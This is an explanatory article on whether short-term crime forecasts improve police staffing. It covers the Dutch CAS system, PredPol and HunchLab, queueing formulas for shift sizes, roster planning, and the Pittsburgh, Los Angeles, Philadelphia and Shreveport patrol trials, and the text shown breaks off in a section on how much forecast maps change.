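# Do Short-Term Crime Forecasts Improve Police Staffing? How to Test Accuracy and Claims of Saved Resources

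## What short-term crime forecasts are and which staffing decisions they can affect

A short-term crime forecast estimates where in a city crime is most likely to occur over a period called the forecast horizon, usually the next shift, day or week, and at most about the next month. Police analysts give a computer model records of the type, place and time of past crimes. The model scores every small area of the city, and supervisors use a ranked list or coloured map of the highest-scoring areas to choose where patrols go. The areas are usually grid cells, which are squares often 120 to 150 metres on a side. The practice is also called place-based predictive policing, as distinct from person-based prediction, which scores named individuals.

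The Dutch police used one such system, the Crime Anticipation System or CAS, for about ten years. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry, part of a Dutch government catalogue of public algorithms, sets out the steps. The software divided each police team's territory into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For every square it counted the incidents of one type of crime in or around the square over a 12-week period, and the known suspects of that type of crime who lived nearby. So information about people went in, though only places came out. Logistic regression, a standard way of turning such counts into a probability, did the rest. In its simplest form, with x₁ for the incidents and x₂ for the suspects, the chance of a new incident in a square is

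p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂))

where b₁ and b₂ are weights that the software fits to past data, and a sets the general level of crime for all squares alike.

The Amsterdam version also forecast when crime was likely. According to Willems's 2014 slides, *CAS Crime anticipation system*, the software first picked the risky places and then sorted past incidents by weekday and by the three eight-hour police shifts. A mugging forecast for 22 February to 7 March 2014 coloured 3% of the map, and 14 of the 58 muggings in that fortnight fell inside the coloured squares. That figure means little unless we know how many would have fallen inside squares chosen by simply counting past muggings.

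Staff at a team's information hub combined the map with other police information, such as what the neighbourhood officer knew, and wrote a recommendation for deploying people and equipment. The map did not trigger patrols automatically. The police also acknowledged in the register that CAS depended on what citizens reported, so a square with no reports might still need officers.

### One evening shift

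Suppose an officer in a medium-sized town works an eight-hour shift, from three in the afternoon until eleven. The officer spends five hours on calls for service, which are requests from the public that police must answer. These calls are about a shoplifter, a road collision, a loud party and a missing teenager, and only the shoplifting is plainly a crime. Briefing and paperwork take another hour. The remaining two hours are uncommitted time, the only part of the shift when a supervisor can freely choose where the officer goes.

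A supervisor's weekly crime forecast flags two map cells. One covers a railway station where thieves have taken bicycles every week for years. The station is a chronic hot spot, a small place that has long had much more crime than most. The other cell covers a street where someone has broken into four vans in the past ten days. This is a temporary hot spot that may be gone by the end of the month. An officer spends 40 minutes at the station and 20 on the street before another call comes in. Those minutes are the patrol dose, the time the officer actually spent in each place rather than the time planned.

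If the bicycle thieves now move to the racks outside the library, that is displacement. Displacement can also be a move to another hour or another kind of crime. If thefts fall at the library too, even though nobody patrolled there, that is a spillover benefit.

In this example, the forecast changed where the officer spent one of the eight hours. Nobody worked fewer hours, and the town still paid for all eight.

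### Three staffing decisions

Police managers make three staffing decisions on different schedules. They decide how many officers to employ mostly through the yearly budget. They set the number working each shift in the roster, usually some weeks ahead so that officers can plan their lives. They decide daily or weekly where on-duty officers spend their uncommitted time, and a sergeant can change that decision at the start of a shift.

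Cohen and Gorr (2005), in *Development of Crime Forecasting and Mapping Systems for Use by Police*, described similar levels of planning for US departments. At the top level, departments plan the staffing of precincts, shifts and car beats (the areas that single patrol cars cover) three to five years ahead. They aim to balance workloads and answer calls within an acceptable time, and they need long-range population forecasts to do so. At the bottom level, they choose where to patrol next. Monthly crime forecasts belong in between, in the meetings where commanders plan the coming month. Under this scheme, decisions about the size of the force or of a shift therefore call for population forecasts rather than monthly crime forecasts.

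A map of risky squares has little bearing on headcount, partly because it ranks the squares without giving a total. Raising *a* in the formula above increases the probability in every square but leaves their order unchanged, so a force that patrols the top 3% of the map will patrol the same squares in a low-crime year and a high-crime one. An analyst could add up the probabilities to get a rough citywide figure with some information about volume, but that figure would lose the fine spatial detail the force bought the software for.

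Crime is also only part of police work. The Home Office's evidence review *The predictors of police demand* (2026) cites estimates that non-crime incidents make up 75% of the incidents police deal with and 83% of the calls control rooms handle. These include antisocial behaviour, road accidents, missing people and mental health incidents. The estimates date from 2018 and 2015 respectively, and they count incidents rather than hours, so they don't reflect the long investigations that violent and sexual offences need. Even so, a manager who used a burglary forecast to decide how many officers to put on the evening shift would leave out most of the reasons people call the police.

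A forecast for next week normally arrives after that week's roster is out. A commander can still respond with overtime or a special squad, and a forecast a month ahead might come early enough to move some shifts. A force can also plan rosters around recurring patterns by time of day. If robberies cluster on Friday nights year after year, it can schedule more staff then, and sorting incidents into eight-hour shifts, as in Amsterdam, makes such patterns easier to see. But a manager can find these long-run averages in a table of past incidents, without a forecast of next week.

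Spatial forecasts could also affect the roster and the budget indirectly. If better-placed patrols prevent crimes, fewer people call the police, officers have less to do, and in time the force could run smaller shifts or employ fewer people. If a quarter of incidents are crimes, a 10% fall in all crime cuts the number of incidents by only 2.5%. The cut would be somewhat larger if the patrols also reduced antisocial behaviour, which the Home Office review counts as non-crime. A claim that a spatial forecast saved posts or shifts needs evidence for every step, including that the force actually reduced its roster.

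### From monthly meetings to commercial software

Early crime forecasting research in the United States was intended for police planning meetings. Departments that used CompStat, a system of regular meetings where commanders answer for their precincts' crime figures, commonly compared each month with the same month a year earlier. Gorr and Olligschlaeger (2002), in *Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*, tested one-month-ahead forecasts against this practice using data from Pittsburgh. They thought forecasting one month ahead was enough for many purposes because police can move many of their resources immediately.

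Their cells were large, about ten blocks or 4,000 feet on a side, so roughly 95 of the Dutch squares would fit into one. They were this large because a model that extrapolates from an area's own history needs data on enough crimes there. Looking back on the Pittsburgh work, Cohen and Gorr estimated that the model needed about 25 to 35 crimes a month in each area, although their own later models suggested that areas as small as census tracts might work. A forecast at this scale could draw a commander's attention to a district, but an analyst with a pin map still had to find the street.

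Gorr and Olligschlaeger illustrated their idea with a fictional meeting set in June 2005. A precinct commander reviews five cells that had been forecast to see a large rise in violent crime in May. The police took special measures in all five, and violence flared up in only one. The commander thinks the squads prevented most of the trouble, though two of the quiet cells had no significant arrests or other signs that any had been coming. The squads then move from the four quiet cells to places with high forecasts for June, and nobody proposes using fewer squads. The story also shows why these systems are hard to judge, since a cell may stay quiet because the patrols worked or because the forecast was wrong.

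Commercial products narrowed forecasts to individual streets and single shifts. The think tank R Street traces the best-known, PredPol, to a collaboration between the Los Angeles Police Department and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. PredPol's developers borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks, treating one crime as a sign that others may soon follow nearby, and the software flagged boxes about 500 feet across. It became the most widely used predictive policing software in the country, and its makers later renamed it Geolitica. HunchLab, a rival from the Philadelphia mapping firm Azavea, combined past crimes with other information about places and times. ShotSpotter, a company known for gunshot detection, bought HunchLab in 2018.

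Cities soon began to drop PredPol. Los Angeles's police inspector general found too little data to show that it had reduced crime, and the department stopped using it in 2020. Santa Cruz, the Californian city where PredPol started, banned predictive policing the same year. Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, concluded that they learned little new from the software. A wider objection was that police records show where officers have looked, so a model trained on them may keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, later took over the clients of PredPol, which had been renamed Geolitica.

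CAS lasted longer. VICE (2020) reported a pilot in Amsterdam in 2014 and a national rollout in 2017, while the Algorithm Register gives October 2015 as the start. After an internal evaluation, the police decided to phase it out from 1 December 2025. The justice minister, Van Weel, explained the decision to parliament in March 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). He wrote that the police had adopted CAS expecting that more information about common crime in a neighbourhood would let them aim their available capacity better. It had helped several teams, but its exact operational added value was unclear. Asked whether CAS ever had clear goals and measurable criteria of success, Van Weel replied that the results of prevention are hard to measure and that the criteria the police had drawn up no longer met current standards. Repairing the shortcomings would have taken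 more effort than the benefits justified.

That is a weak result after a decade of use, but it doesn't show that CAS failed. The police had hoped CAS would help them decide better where their existing officers should spend their time. The minister's answers contain no estimate of hours or money saved.

### Who uses forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Stand-alone forecasting products are now much less common in the United States. R Street describes a market in which SoundThinking includes prediction in a wider suite, while other companies offer real-time crime centres and camera systems. This makes current use harder to count, because a department may have a forecasting function without having bought a product labelled as forecasting.

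Some systems that look like forecasting tools mainly help police respond to current calls and map past incidents. Ali, in *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time*, described a demonstration of the Dubai force's mapping platform in November 2026. The platform shows emergency reports as they arrive, recommends the fastest routes, and lets operators redraw patrol areas when the nearest car is busy. Operators can also see where fights or thefts keep recurring and send extra patrols there. The force says it wants shorter response times, with a target of three minutes for emergencies, and more efficient deployment. Most of these functions concern calls for service, which officers would have to answer anyway. Showing where fights or thefts recur is hot spot mapping, and Ali mentions no forecast for the next shift or week.

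The largest official plan is for a real-time, interactive crime map of England and Wales, which the UK government announced in August 2025 in the press release *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*. The map would predict where knife crime is likely to occur and detect early signs of antisocial behaviour. It is meant to be fully operational by 2030. It could use data shared between police, councils and social services, including previous incident locations, criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders. An initial £4 million was to pay for prototypes by April 2026. The government says the map is meant to let police and their partners direct resources to where crime is concentrating.

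A second phase followed in the spring. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026), the map is one of five projects that share the £50 million and will cover knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft, retail crime and antisocial behaviour at street level. UKRI, the national research funder, still listed the map as something to develop by 2030 on its *Safer Streets mission* page, last updated in July 2026. The target for the neighbourhood pilots that will use the map is a 30% reduction in the crimes they address. UKRI sets no target for police hours or spending in this part of the programme.

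The Home Office has given forces a simpler tool. In April 2026 it announced, in *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, that it had shared maps of the worst knife-crime locations at a precision of 0.1 square kilometres, about six times the area of a CAS square. The maps show the streets and times at which knife crime occurs, and the announcement does not describe a forecast. This better targeting came with higher spending, as the Home Office also provided more than £26 million for extra patrols, cameras and other measures in 27 forces, whose areas account for 90% of knife crime in England and Wales.

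The officer numbers that British ministers quote are for policies other than crime forecasting. The 2025 press release that introduced the crime map also mentions 13,000 additional officers, community support officers and volunteer constables for neighbourhood policing, but the government made that commitment separately. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reported that a national AI hub could free up 3,000 officers for frontline duties by speeding up investigations and automating administrative work, so that figure is not evidence about crime forecasts.

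## Setting the number of officers on each shift

Police managers can set the size of a shift from its workload, meaning the calls officers will have to answer and the time those calls take. A guidebook by Wilson and Weiss, summarised by the US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs, describes this method in six steps. An analyst counts past calls by hour, weekday and month, sorts them by type, and estimates how long they keep officers busy. The analyst then works out how many officers the force must employ to put one on duty, sets performance objectives, and calculates how many staff are needed.

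If an evening brings six calls an hour and each keeps a car busy for 45 minutes, the load is 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 cars busy on average. The force needs a comfortable margin above this average because calls come in bunches. With only five cars, the force could just about do the work, but about three in four callers would have to wait for a car, and their average wait would be an hour and a half.

The time officers spend on each call matters as much as the number of calls. *Estimating the nature and scale of response police demand* (Hass and Birks, 2024) analysed incidents that West Yorkshire Police attended in Bradford between 2017 and 2022. The time officers took varied considerably between types of incident, and even among incidents of the same type. Two evenings with the same number of calls can therefore need quite different numbers of cars.

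### The chance that a call must wait

Managers can choose the margin by deciding how often a caller may find every car busy. The usual formula for this is Erlang C, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who worked on telephone exchanges. For a load of A and c cars on duty,

P(wait) = B / (S + B)

S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(c−1)/(c−1)!

B = (A^c / c!) × c / (c − A)

S covers cases where at least one car is free, and B covers cases where all are busy. The formula works only if c is larger than A, because otherwise the queue grows without end. With a load of 4.5 and eight cars, S is 82.2 and B is 9.5, so the chance of waiting is about 10%. With seven cars, it is about 22%. The table gives the chance of waiting for several loads.

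| Load (cars busy on average) | 7 cars | 8 cars | 9 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 4.05 | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| 4.5 | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| 5.4 | 43% | 23% | 12% |

If the load falls by 10%, to 4.05, seven cars would leave 14% of callers waiting. A force that lets at most 10% wait would therefore still need all eight cars. Callers would benefit, since only 6% of them would wait with eight cars. The load would have to fall by about 16% before seven cars could match the old level of service.

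The steps are this coarse because the district is small. Call centres often estimate the staff they need as the load plus a multiple of its square root. In *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (2008), a study of call-centre staffing, a multiple of one gives a 22% chance of delay. Here that multiple gives 4.5 + √4.5 = 6.6, or seven cars after rounding up, which agrees with the table. At ten times the load, the same rule adds 6.7 cars, a margin of 15% instead of 47%, and a 10% fall in load would release several cars. A force that staffs every small district separately needs more spare cars than one that lets cars cross district boundaries, although cars that cross boundaries have further to drive.

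Whether a car is spare also depends on the staffing standard. The National Policing Institute's *Demand Analysis for Police Staffing* (2026) describes a Chicago analysis that set out to reassign cars so that none spent more than 60% of its time on calls. Under that cap, a load of 4.5 needs eight cars and a load of 4.05 needs seven. So the same 10% fall lets a commander release a car under the 60% cap but not under the 10% waiting standard.

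Managers can also choose to schedule more officers so that each has more uncommitted time. Management consultants at the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) preferred a proactive style in which officers spend about 40% to 50% of their time on prevention and similar work. They acknowledged that this requires more officers. In the example, reserving 50% of officers' time instead of 40% raises the requirement from eight cars to nine, with no change in calls.

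### Where police work departs from the formula

Police work does not meet most of the conditions required for Erlang C to be exact. Calls must arrive independently at a steady rate, and handling times must follow an exponential distribution (many short jobs and a few very long ones). Each call must take one car, any car must be able to take any call, and callers must wait their turn without giving up.

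When calls arrive independently at a steady rate, their counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. *Forecasting emergency medical service call arrival rates* (2011) describes this as the standard industry assumption for hourly calls. In *Daily Emergency Call Volume Forecasting using Univariate and Multivariate TimeGPT*, Fass and Ziou (2026) found that the variance of daily ambulance calls from two regions of Quebec was five times the average. Some of that variance comes from seasonal changes that a planner can foresee, but their best model still had a typical error (the root mean square) of about 25 calls a day, compared with about 17 for a Poisson process with a perfectly known rate. Real queues are therefore likely to be worse than the table suggests.

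Many incidents also need more than one car. If a quarter of the calls in the example needed two cars, the load would rise to about 5.6, and eight cars would leave roughly 28% of callers waiting. The force would need ten cars to bring that share back under 10%. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the request for a second car as a separate job that can wait.

Prioritising incidents has the opposite effect. Dispatchers can leave the least urgent incidents until demand falls, so urgent callers should wait less often than a single-queue formula implies. West Midlands Police's *Force Response Deployment on Bank Holidays* (2022) covers three grades of incident, which call for a response within 15 minutes, 60 minutes or 24 hours. On ordinary days, the most urgent grade made up 47% of these incidents and the 24-hour grade about 16%. A force with good records can replay its own calls in a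 simulation, which will probably be more useful than Erlang C.

### From cars to a roster

A police department must employ more officers than it puts on duty each day, because no officer works every day. The City of Madison, Wisconsin, uses the term "shift relief factor" for the number of officers needed to keep one on a shift every day of the year. Suppose an officer has 104 rest days, 30 days of leave, 10 days of training and 8 sick days a year. The officer is then on patrol for 213 days, so the relief factor is 365 / 213, or about 1.7. Staffing eight single-officer cars on each of three daily shifts would therefore take about 41 officers.

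Shift length also limits how closely staffing can match demand. If a force with eight-hour shifts needs a ninth car to handle calls only from nine until eleven at night, it must also pay for six hours when it doesn't need the car. The National Policing Institute, which sells staffing analyses, suggests extra shifts at peak hours or ten-hour shifts that overlap. Three ten-hour shifts give six hours of overlap a day, but the force pays for 30 hours of cover every 24 hours.

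Officers also need advance notice of their shifts. Monks and Allen, in *Predicting Ambulance Call, Incident and Response data by hour or by day*, describe a model that gives the ambulance service in south-west England hourly forecasts up to six weeks ahead, which the service's planners convert into rota patterns.

West Midlands Police followed these steps for its bank holidays. The force used to put 138 response staff on every one. Its analysts forecast the number of incidents on each of the next eight and allocated staff in proportion. The Christmas Day holiday, with 942 expected incidents, went down to 115 staff, and Good Friday, with 1,319, went up to 161. The total stayed at 1,104 staff days, so the change only moved hours between dates.

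The analysts then split each day's staff by the usual share of incidents on each shift. One of the figures behind those shares looks wrong. Christmas Days that fall on a working day average 1,048 incidents at night, while no other bank holiday averages more than 398, yet the force describes Christmas as normally its quietest holiday. The error, if it is one, did not affect this roster because the 2022 holiday moved to 27 December and the analysts used other figures. It could have put more than half of the officers working a future Christmas Day on the wrong hours. The method also counts incidents without measuring how long they take, which is risky given what Hass and Birks found in Bradford.

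### What a better call forecast can change

Suppose half of all evenings have 20% more calls than average and half have 20% fewer, so the load is 5.4 or 3.6. With eight cars every evening, about 15% of callers wait, because most calls come on the busy evenings. A manager who knows which evenings will be busy can put nine cars on those and seven on the quiet ones. The force pays for the same number of hours, and the share of callers who wait falls to about 11%.

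The forecast could also save car shifts. Without knowing which evenings are busy, the force needs nine cars every evening to get the share below 10%, or 18 car shifts over two evenings. With a perfect forecast it needs 17, nine for the busy evening and eight for the quiet one. But if the busy evenings are simply Fridays, the manager already knew that, and the saved shift should not be credited to the forecast.

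After the roster is published, a manager can still use a weekly forecast to move a training day, refuse a late leave request or offer overtime. West Midlands Police's *Force Contact Demand Forecasting* (2021) proposed a tool for this kind of planning in the control room. The tool would forecast emergency and non-emergency calls, handling times and abandoned calls a week ahead, and account for breaks, shift patterns and planned leave. In a separate project, West Midlands Police (2022) planned to compare weekly and monthly forecasts with its staffing ratios to look for overstaffing and understaffing.

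The results to measure are overtime, understaffed hours and overstaffed hours. An hour is understaffed if fewer cars were on duty than the actual calls required, and overstaffed if there were more. The 2008 call-centre study scored forecasts similarly, by comparing the staffing they implied with the staffing a planner would have chosen knowing the true call volumes. The two kinds of error don't cost the same, because overtime can fill a gap at short notice, but a force rarely gets its money back for an officer already on the roster.

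A forecast helps set shift numbers only to the extent that it is more accurate than what a manager could read off last month's figures. *Forecasting Hourly Police Call for Service Volumes* (Duggan, 2025) compared several models of hourly police calls in New Orleans with a naive seasonal forecast, which repeats the value from an earlier point in the cycle. The best model, a neural network, was off by 13.5% on average, and a more conventional tree-based model was close behind. That error has to be compared with the naive forecast's to show how much the model could improve a roster.

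West Midlands Police tested 22 combinations of models and data and chose one that was off by 4.6% a day over a three-month test, and by 6.6% on bank holidays in longer tests. The force's error tables don't include a simple average for comparison, but one might have come close, because a table of averages by month and weekday would capture most of the patterns in the chosen model. In that model, Fridays are 10% above the weekly mean and Sundays 6% below, summers are about 10% up and winters 10% down, and half of the bank holidays differ from the underlying trend by less than 2%.

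The clearest comparisons with a simple average come from ambulance services. Fass and Ziou used the Quebec calls from 2012 to 2016 to forecast each ordinary day of 2017, and compared seven models with the average of the latest seven days. When the models used only past calls, only SARIMAX, a long-established statistical method that can allow for a weekly cycle, clearly beat the seven-day average. Its average error was 24% lower one day ahead (19.3 calls against 25.4) and 15% lower seven days ahead (22.6 against 26.6). TimeGPT, a large model pretrained on about 100 billion observations from many fields, did not beat the seven-day average by a statistically significant margin. Adding weather, calendar and population data helped some simple models, and the best of them had an error 12% lower than the seven-day average's when forecasting seven days ahead.

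The comparison may overstate even SARIMAX's advantage. A seven-day average gives the same forecast for a Friday as for a Sunday, so part of the gain could come simply from capturing the weekly pattern. An average of recent Fridays would have been harder to beat. In a companion paper, *Means vs. Foundation Models for Emergency Call Forecasting*, Fass, Ziou and Auclair-Fortier (2026) found no significant difference between TimeGPT and two adjustable kinds of average. They chose the settings for those averages using the same 2017 data as the comparison, which favours the averages somewhat.

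The gain in accuracy looks small when converted into patrol cars. Seven days ahead, SARIMAX forecasts were four calls a day closer to the actual number than the average was. At 45 minutes per call, four calls take three hours, or an eighth of one car's time over 24 hours. Calls cluster at certain times, so the gain could be larger in a busy hour, but daily totals can't show that. Police forces would need to run the same test for each hour, comparing the forecast with the average for that hour and weekday over the past month or year.

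### How much of the work is crime

A call forecast has to include non-crime incidents, which *The predictors of police demand* estimates at about 75% of the total. The Home Office review also cites Hadjipavlou and colleagues (2018) for the point that these incidents take up a large proportion of police resources. The non-crime label can be uncertain, because a call about a missing teenager or a shouting neighbour may turn out to involve a crime, and an officer has to attend to find out.

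Most of the review is about what predicts demand. It draws on 1,114 analyses from 62 British papers and identifies 49 predictors of 27 kinds of crime and non-crime demand. For example, road accidents are more common where there are more junctions and heavier traffic, and burglary and robbery are more common in deprived areas. The review emphasizes that these are associations, not causes. Deprivation and road layouts also take years to change, so they are more useful for planning the size of the force in 2030 than for staffing a shift next Friday.

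In the worked example, the load had to fall by 16% before a car could be spared. If crimes are a quarter of incidents and each takes as long as any other incident, crime would have to fall by about two-thirds to free a car. If each crime takes twice as long, crimes make up 40% of the load, and crime would still have to fall by about 40%.

### Placing a fixed number of cars

Once the roster has fixed the number of cars, a forecast of where crime will occur can help a commander position them. Brandt, Dlugosch and colleagues simulated this decision for San Francisco in *Prescriptive Analytics in Urban Policing Operations* (*Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, 2022; online 2021). They took 23,642 incidents from August and September 2013, divided the city into 300-metre square tiles, and forecast thefts and assaults for each four-hour block from the four weeks before it. An optimisation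 program then placed 5, 25 or 50 cars.

The program placed cars either to maximize coverage or to minimize the average distance from each crime to the nearest car. Coverage is the share of crimes that happen within 500 metres of a car. It is a proxy for deterrence, and average distance is a proxy for response time. To maximize coverage, the program chose the positions with the largest sum of δ × w across tiles, where δ is the forecast amount of crime in a tile and w is 1 if a car is within 500 metres of the tile and 0 otherwise. The two goals conflict because maximizing coverage concentrates cars in the busiest areas, while minimizing distance spreads them across the city.

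Past crime data accounted for nearly all of the forecasts' accuracy. For assaults, adding Twitter messages and data about shops and other places raised a ranking-quality score from 0.848 to at most 0.851, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets close to 1. Better forecasts usually led to better placements. With only five cars, however, a forecast with a slightly lower score gave the best coverage of assaults, probably because it identified the worst areas well and five cars can't reach the others.

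Brandt and colleagues also deliberately worsened some forecasts, lowering their scores to about 0.75 to 0.77. When the program used these forecasts to optimise coverage, it spread the cars more widely, which reduced coverage somewhat but shortened the average distance. Some of these placements were Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other placement in the study did better on one goal without doing worse on the other. This does little to justify using a weak forecast, because the study optimised for only one goal at a time. A good forecast combined with a compromise between the goals might have beaten these placements.

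The results also depended on which crime the program used to place cars. When it placed 25 cars for assaults, they covered fewer thefts than cars placed for thefts. But in the best runs that aimed for coverage, the average distance to a theft was shorter with the cars placed for assaults. The downtown cluster of assaults is smaller than the cluster of thefts, so covering it took fewer cars and left more for other districts.

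In the simulation, the nearest car is always available. Brandt and colleagues thought this would matter little with 25 cars or more, since the city had only about 25 thefts and assaults in each four-hour block. But their data contain about 65 incidents of all kinds per block. At 45 minutes each, these would keep an average of 12 of the 25 cars busy, so the nearest car would often be unavailable. The available cars would then be further from each crime than in the simulation, and commanders would have only about half the fleet left to place by forecast.

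## Turning a weekly forecast into patrol assignments

After assigning officers to answer calls, a commander still has to decide where to send the rest. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) describes a year-long trial in which Pittsburgh police used a weekly forecast to do this, starting in November 2017. Every week the researchers updated the records of crimes and emergency calls, scored the city's cells and gave the police a list of 36. The police wanted officers to spend an average of 15 minutes in each of those cells on every shift.

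Other forces set up their forecasts differently. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, by Mohler, Short and colleagues, reports on PredPol's model in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Two of the researchers co-founded PredPol. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) used HunchLab in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*. The research institute RAND evaluated a forecast that police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built themselves and tried in 2012.

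| | Pittsburgh | Los Angeles | Philadelphia | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Homicide, rape, robbery, aggravated assault | Burglary, car theft, theft from vehicles | Property crime, later violent crime | Six kinds of burglary and theft |
| Side of a cell | 500 feet (152 m) | 150 m | 500 feet (152 m) | 400 feet (122 m) |
| Horizon | One week | 12 hours (24 in one division) | Eight hours | One month |
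| Cells flagged | 36 in the city | 20 per division | 3 per district | All with a predicted probability of 40% or more |
| Patrol time | 15 minutes per shift | Whatever time officers had free | A dedicated car in half of the districts | Overtime patrols |

### What each choice costs

Pittsburgh chose serious violent crimes partly because people tend to report them whether or not an officer is nearby. This reduces the risk that the model will keep sending patrols back to the same places just because they were patrolled before. But these crimes are rare, so the model has little data to learn from. The city had 1,461 in the trial year, excluding domestic incidents. Since 36 cells made up 0.5% of the city, there must be about 7,200 cells in total. At that rate, the average cell has one of these crimes about every five years.

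Los Angeles had more data because its three crime types made up 55% of reported crime. But when a force pools several types, the most common one has the most influence on the map. Moews (2025), in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis*, sorted 22 years of Chicago crime reports into eight hot spots and the rest of the city. Theft made up 80% of the reports in the downtown hot spot and 48% outside the hot spots. A force using a pooled map would send officers downtown mainly because of theft, even if their commander was more worried about robbery.

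Cells can be too large or too small. Shreveport's police first forecast crime for whole districts and beats, but found this too coarse to act on. But Mohler and colleagues note that officers can cover a few large hot spots more easily than many small ones with the same total area. In Philadelphia, a cell was little more than a city block and many streets were one-way, so officers had to drive out of a cell to get back into it. Ratcliffe and colleagues therefore counted the ring of cells around each flagged cell as part of the patrolled area, which increased it from three cells per district to about 20.

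A short forecast period gives officers more precise times to patrol, but very few crimes occur in each period. In the Philadelphia districts that patrolled as usual, about 40% of the eight-hour shifts in the property-crime phase had no reported property crime anywhere in the district, and about 70% of shifts in the violent-crime phase had no violent crime. The software still had to flag three cells per district every day.

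The number of cells should depend on the available patrol time. The Pittsburgh programme was meant to use roughly half of patrol officers' uncommitted time. With more cells, each would have received less time, and the added cells would have had less crime. Giving every district the same number of cells is simple but wasteful. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that this made HunchLab less accurate, because the software had to flag cells in quiet districts and could not flag extra ones in busy districts.

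### From the ranked list to the street

In Los Angeles, the software received new crime reports every hour. At four each morning it refitted the model to the past 365 days of crime, scored every cell and picked the 20 highest-scoring cells for each shift. Commanders printed a map with the nearest cross streets and handed it out at roll call.

Doing this by hand takes much longer. The Los Angeles analysts whose maps were compared with the software's spent 1.5 to 2 hours a day making them, and the Kent analyst spent three to four. RAND concluded that Shreveport's mostly manual process was too much work to keep up for more than about six months. Automation could save analysts' time, although the analysts in Los Angeles and Kent were placing boxes only because the trial required it.

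Officers may not deliver all the patrol minutes assigned to a cell. Pittsburgh's plan called for 45 minutes a day in each of 36 cells, or 27 hours of patrol a day across the city. Officers delivered 35.5 minutes per cell, or about 21 hours. Los Angeles set no minimum and asked officers to visit the boxes when they had time. The average visit lasted 20 minutes, and each box on the model's list got about 31 minutes a day. Visit lengths followed the pattern expected if officers stayed until the next call came in, so patrol time probably depended mostly on how busy the shift was.

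Supervisors also need a record of the visits so they can tell a poor forecast from a patrol that never arrived. Los Angeles officers logged each arrival and departure on the computer in their car. Philadelphia's cars had no location trackers, so researchers rode along on 101 shifts and noted every 15 minutes what the officers were doing. In Pittsburgh, the researchers counted a visit by car as a third of a visit on foot, because they expected car visits to last five minutes and foot visits 15.

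### Four ways to score a cell

The simplest model is the moving average. An analyst counts the crimes in each cell over a fixed period, such as the past 12 months, and ranks the cells by their totals. Anyone can check the result, but a crime 11 months ago counts as much as one yesterday, so a new problem is slow to affect the ranking. In the earlier example of an evening shift, the railway station with a bicycle theft every week would score 52, while the street with four recent van break-ins would score 4 and probably be left off the list.

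Kernel density smoothing also counts past crimes, but it spreads each one over the surrounding area, so a crime just across a cell boundary still matters. With the usual bell-shaped curve, a crime at distance d from the centre of a cell gets the weight

e^(−d² / 2h²)

where h, the bandwidth, sets how far the influence reaches. If h is 200 metres, a crime 200 metres away counts for 61% of one at the centre, and a crime 400 metres away for 14%. A wide bandwidth blurs the map. RAND found that Shreveport's analysts made little use of this method because the hot spots were large and rarely changed, and officers soon knew where they were.

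PredPol's model is called self-exciting because each crime temporarily raises the forecast for its cell. In the version that Mohler and colleagues tested, the expected number of crimes per day in a cell at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the cell's constant background rate. The sum includes every past crime in the cell, but none from neighbouring cells, and tᵢ is the time of crime i. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly triggers. ω controls how fast this effect fades, and the average delay between a crime and those it directly triggers is 1/ω days.

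For illustration, let θ be 0.2 and ω be 0.1 per day, so that one crime in five sets off another, after ten days on average. Suppose the van break-ins happened 1, 3, 6 and 10 days ago on a street with a background rate of 0.002 crimes a day, or less than one a year. The four boosts add up to

0.02 × (0.90 + 0.74 + 0.55 + 0.37) = 0.051

This raises the street's rate to 0.053 crimes a day, more than 25 times its background rate. The station still ranks higher, at about 0.15, nearly all of it background. If the 20th-ranked cell has a rate of 0.03, the street is on today's list, but it will drop off in about six days if no more crimes occur there.

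The computer must estimate μ, θ and ω from records of past crimes, which don't show which crimes set off others. It starts with guessed values and calculates, for each crime, the probability that an earlier one triggered it. It then uses those probabilities to improve the values, and repeats both steps until the values barely change. With the values above, there is a 95% chance that one of the other three break-ins set off the latest van break-in.

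Machine-learning models can use many more kinds of information. HunchLab's inputs included crime counts over periods from three days to a year, the time of day and week, distances to schools and hospitals, and census figures such as income and vacant housing. Its main method, boosting, builds several hundred decision trees in sequence. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to predict whether a crime will occur, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The software then converts the resulting scores into expected numbers of crimes.

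A training set can be very large and still contain few crimes. Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?* describes how HunchLab divided Lincoln, Nebraska, into 12,000 cells and three years into 26,000 hours, which makes 312 million combinations, nearly all without a crime. It can also be hard to find out which inputs drive a model's forecasts. When Ratcliffe and colleagues wrote up their Philadelphia trial, the log files showing which inputs had mattered were no longer available because HunchLab had changed owners.

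Pittsburgh chose half of the cells with a 12-month moving average, which identified chronic hot spots, and half with a small neural network, which identified temporary ones. The network combined the past year's counts for 14 types of crime and 11 types of emergency call into ten weighted sums, passed each through a simple curve, and used the results to make its forecast. Fitzpatrick and colleagues trained it to predict how far crime in a cell would rise above that cell's one-year average, so that it would find places where crime was rising even if they were usually quiet.

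### How much the map changes

A force benefits from replanning its patrols every week only if the places that need patrols change that often. Otherwise it could keep using last month's list of places to patrol.

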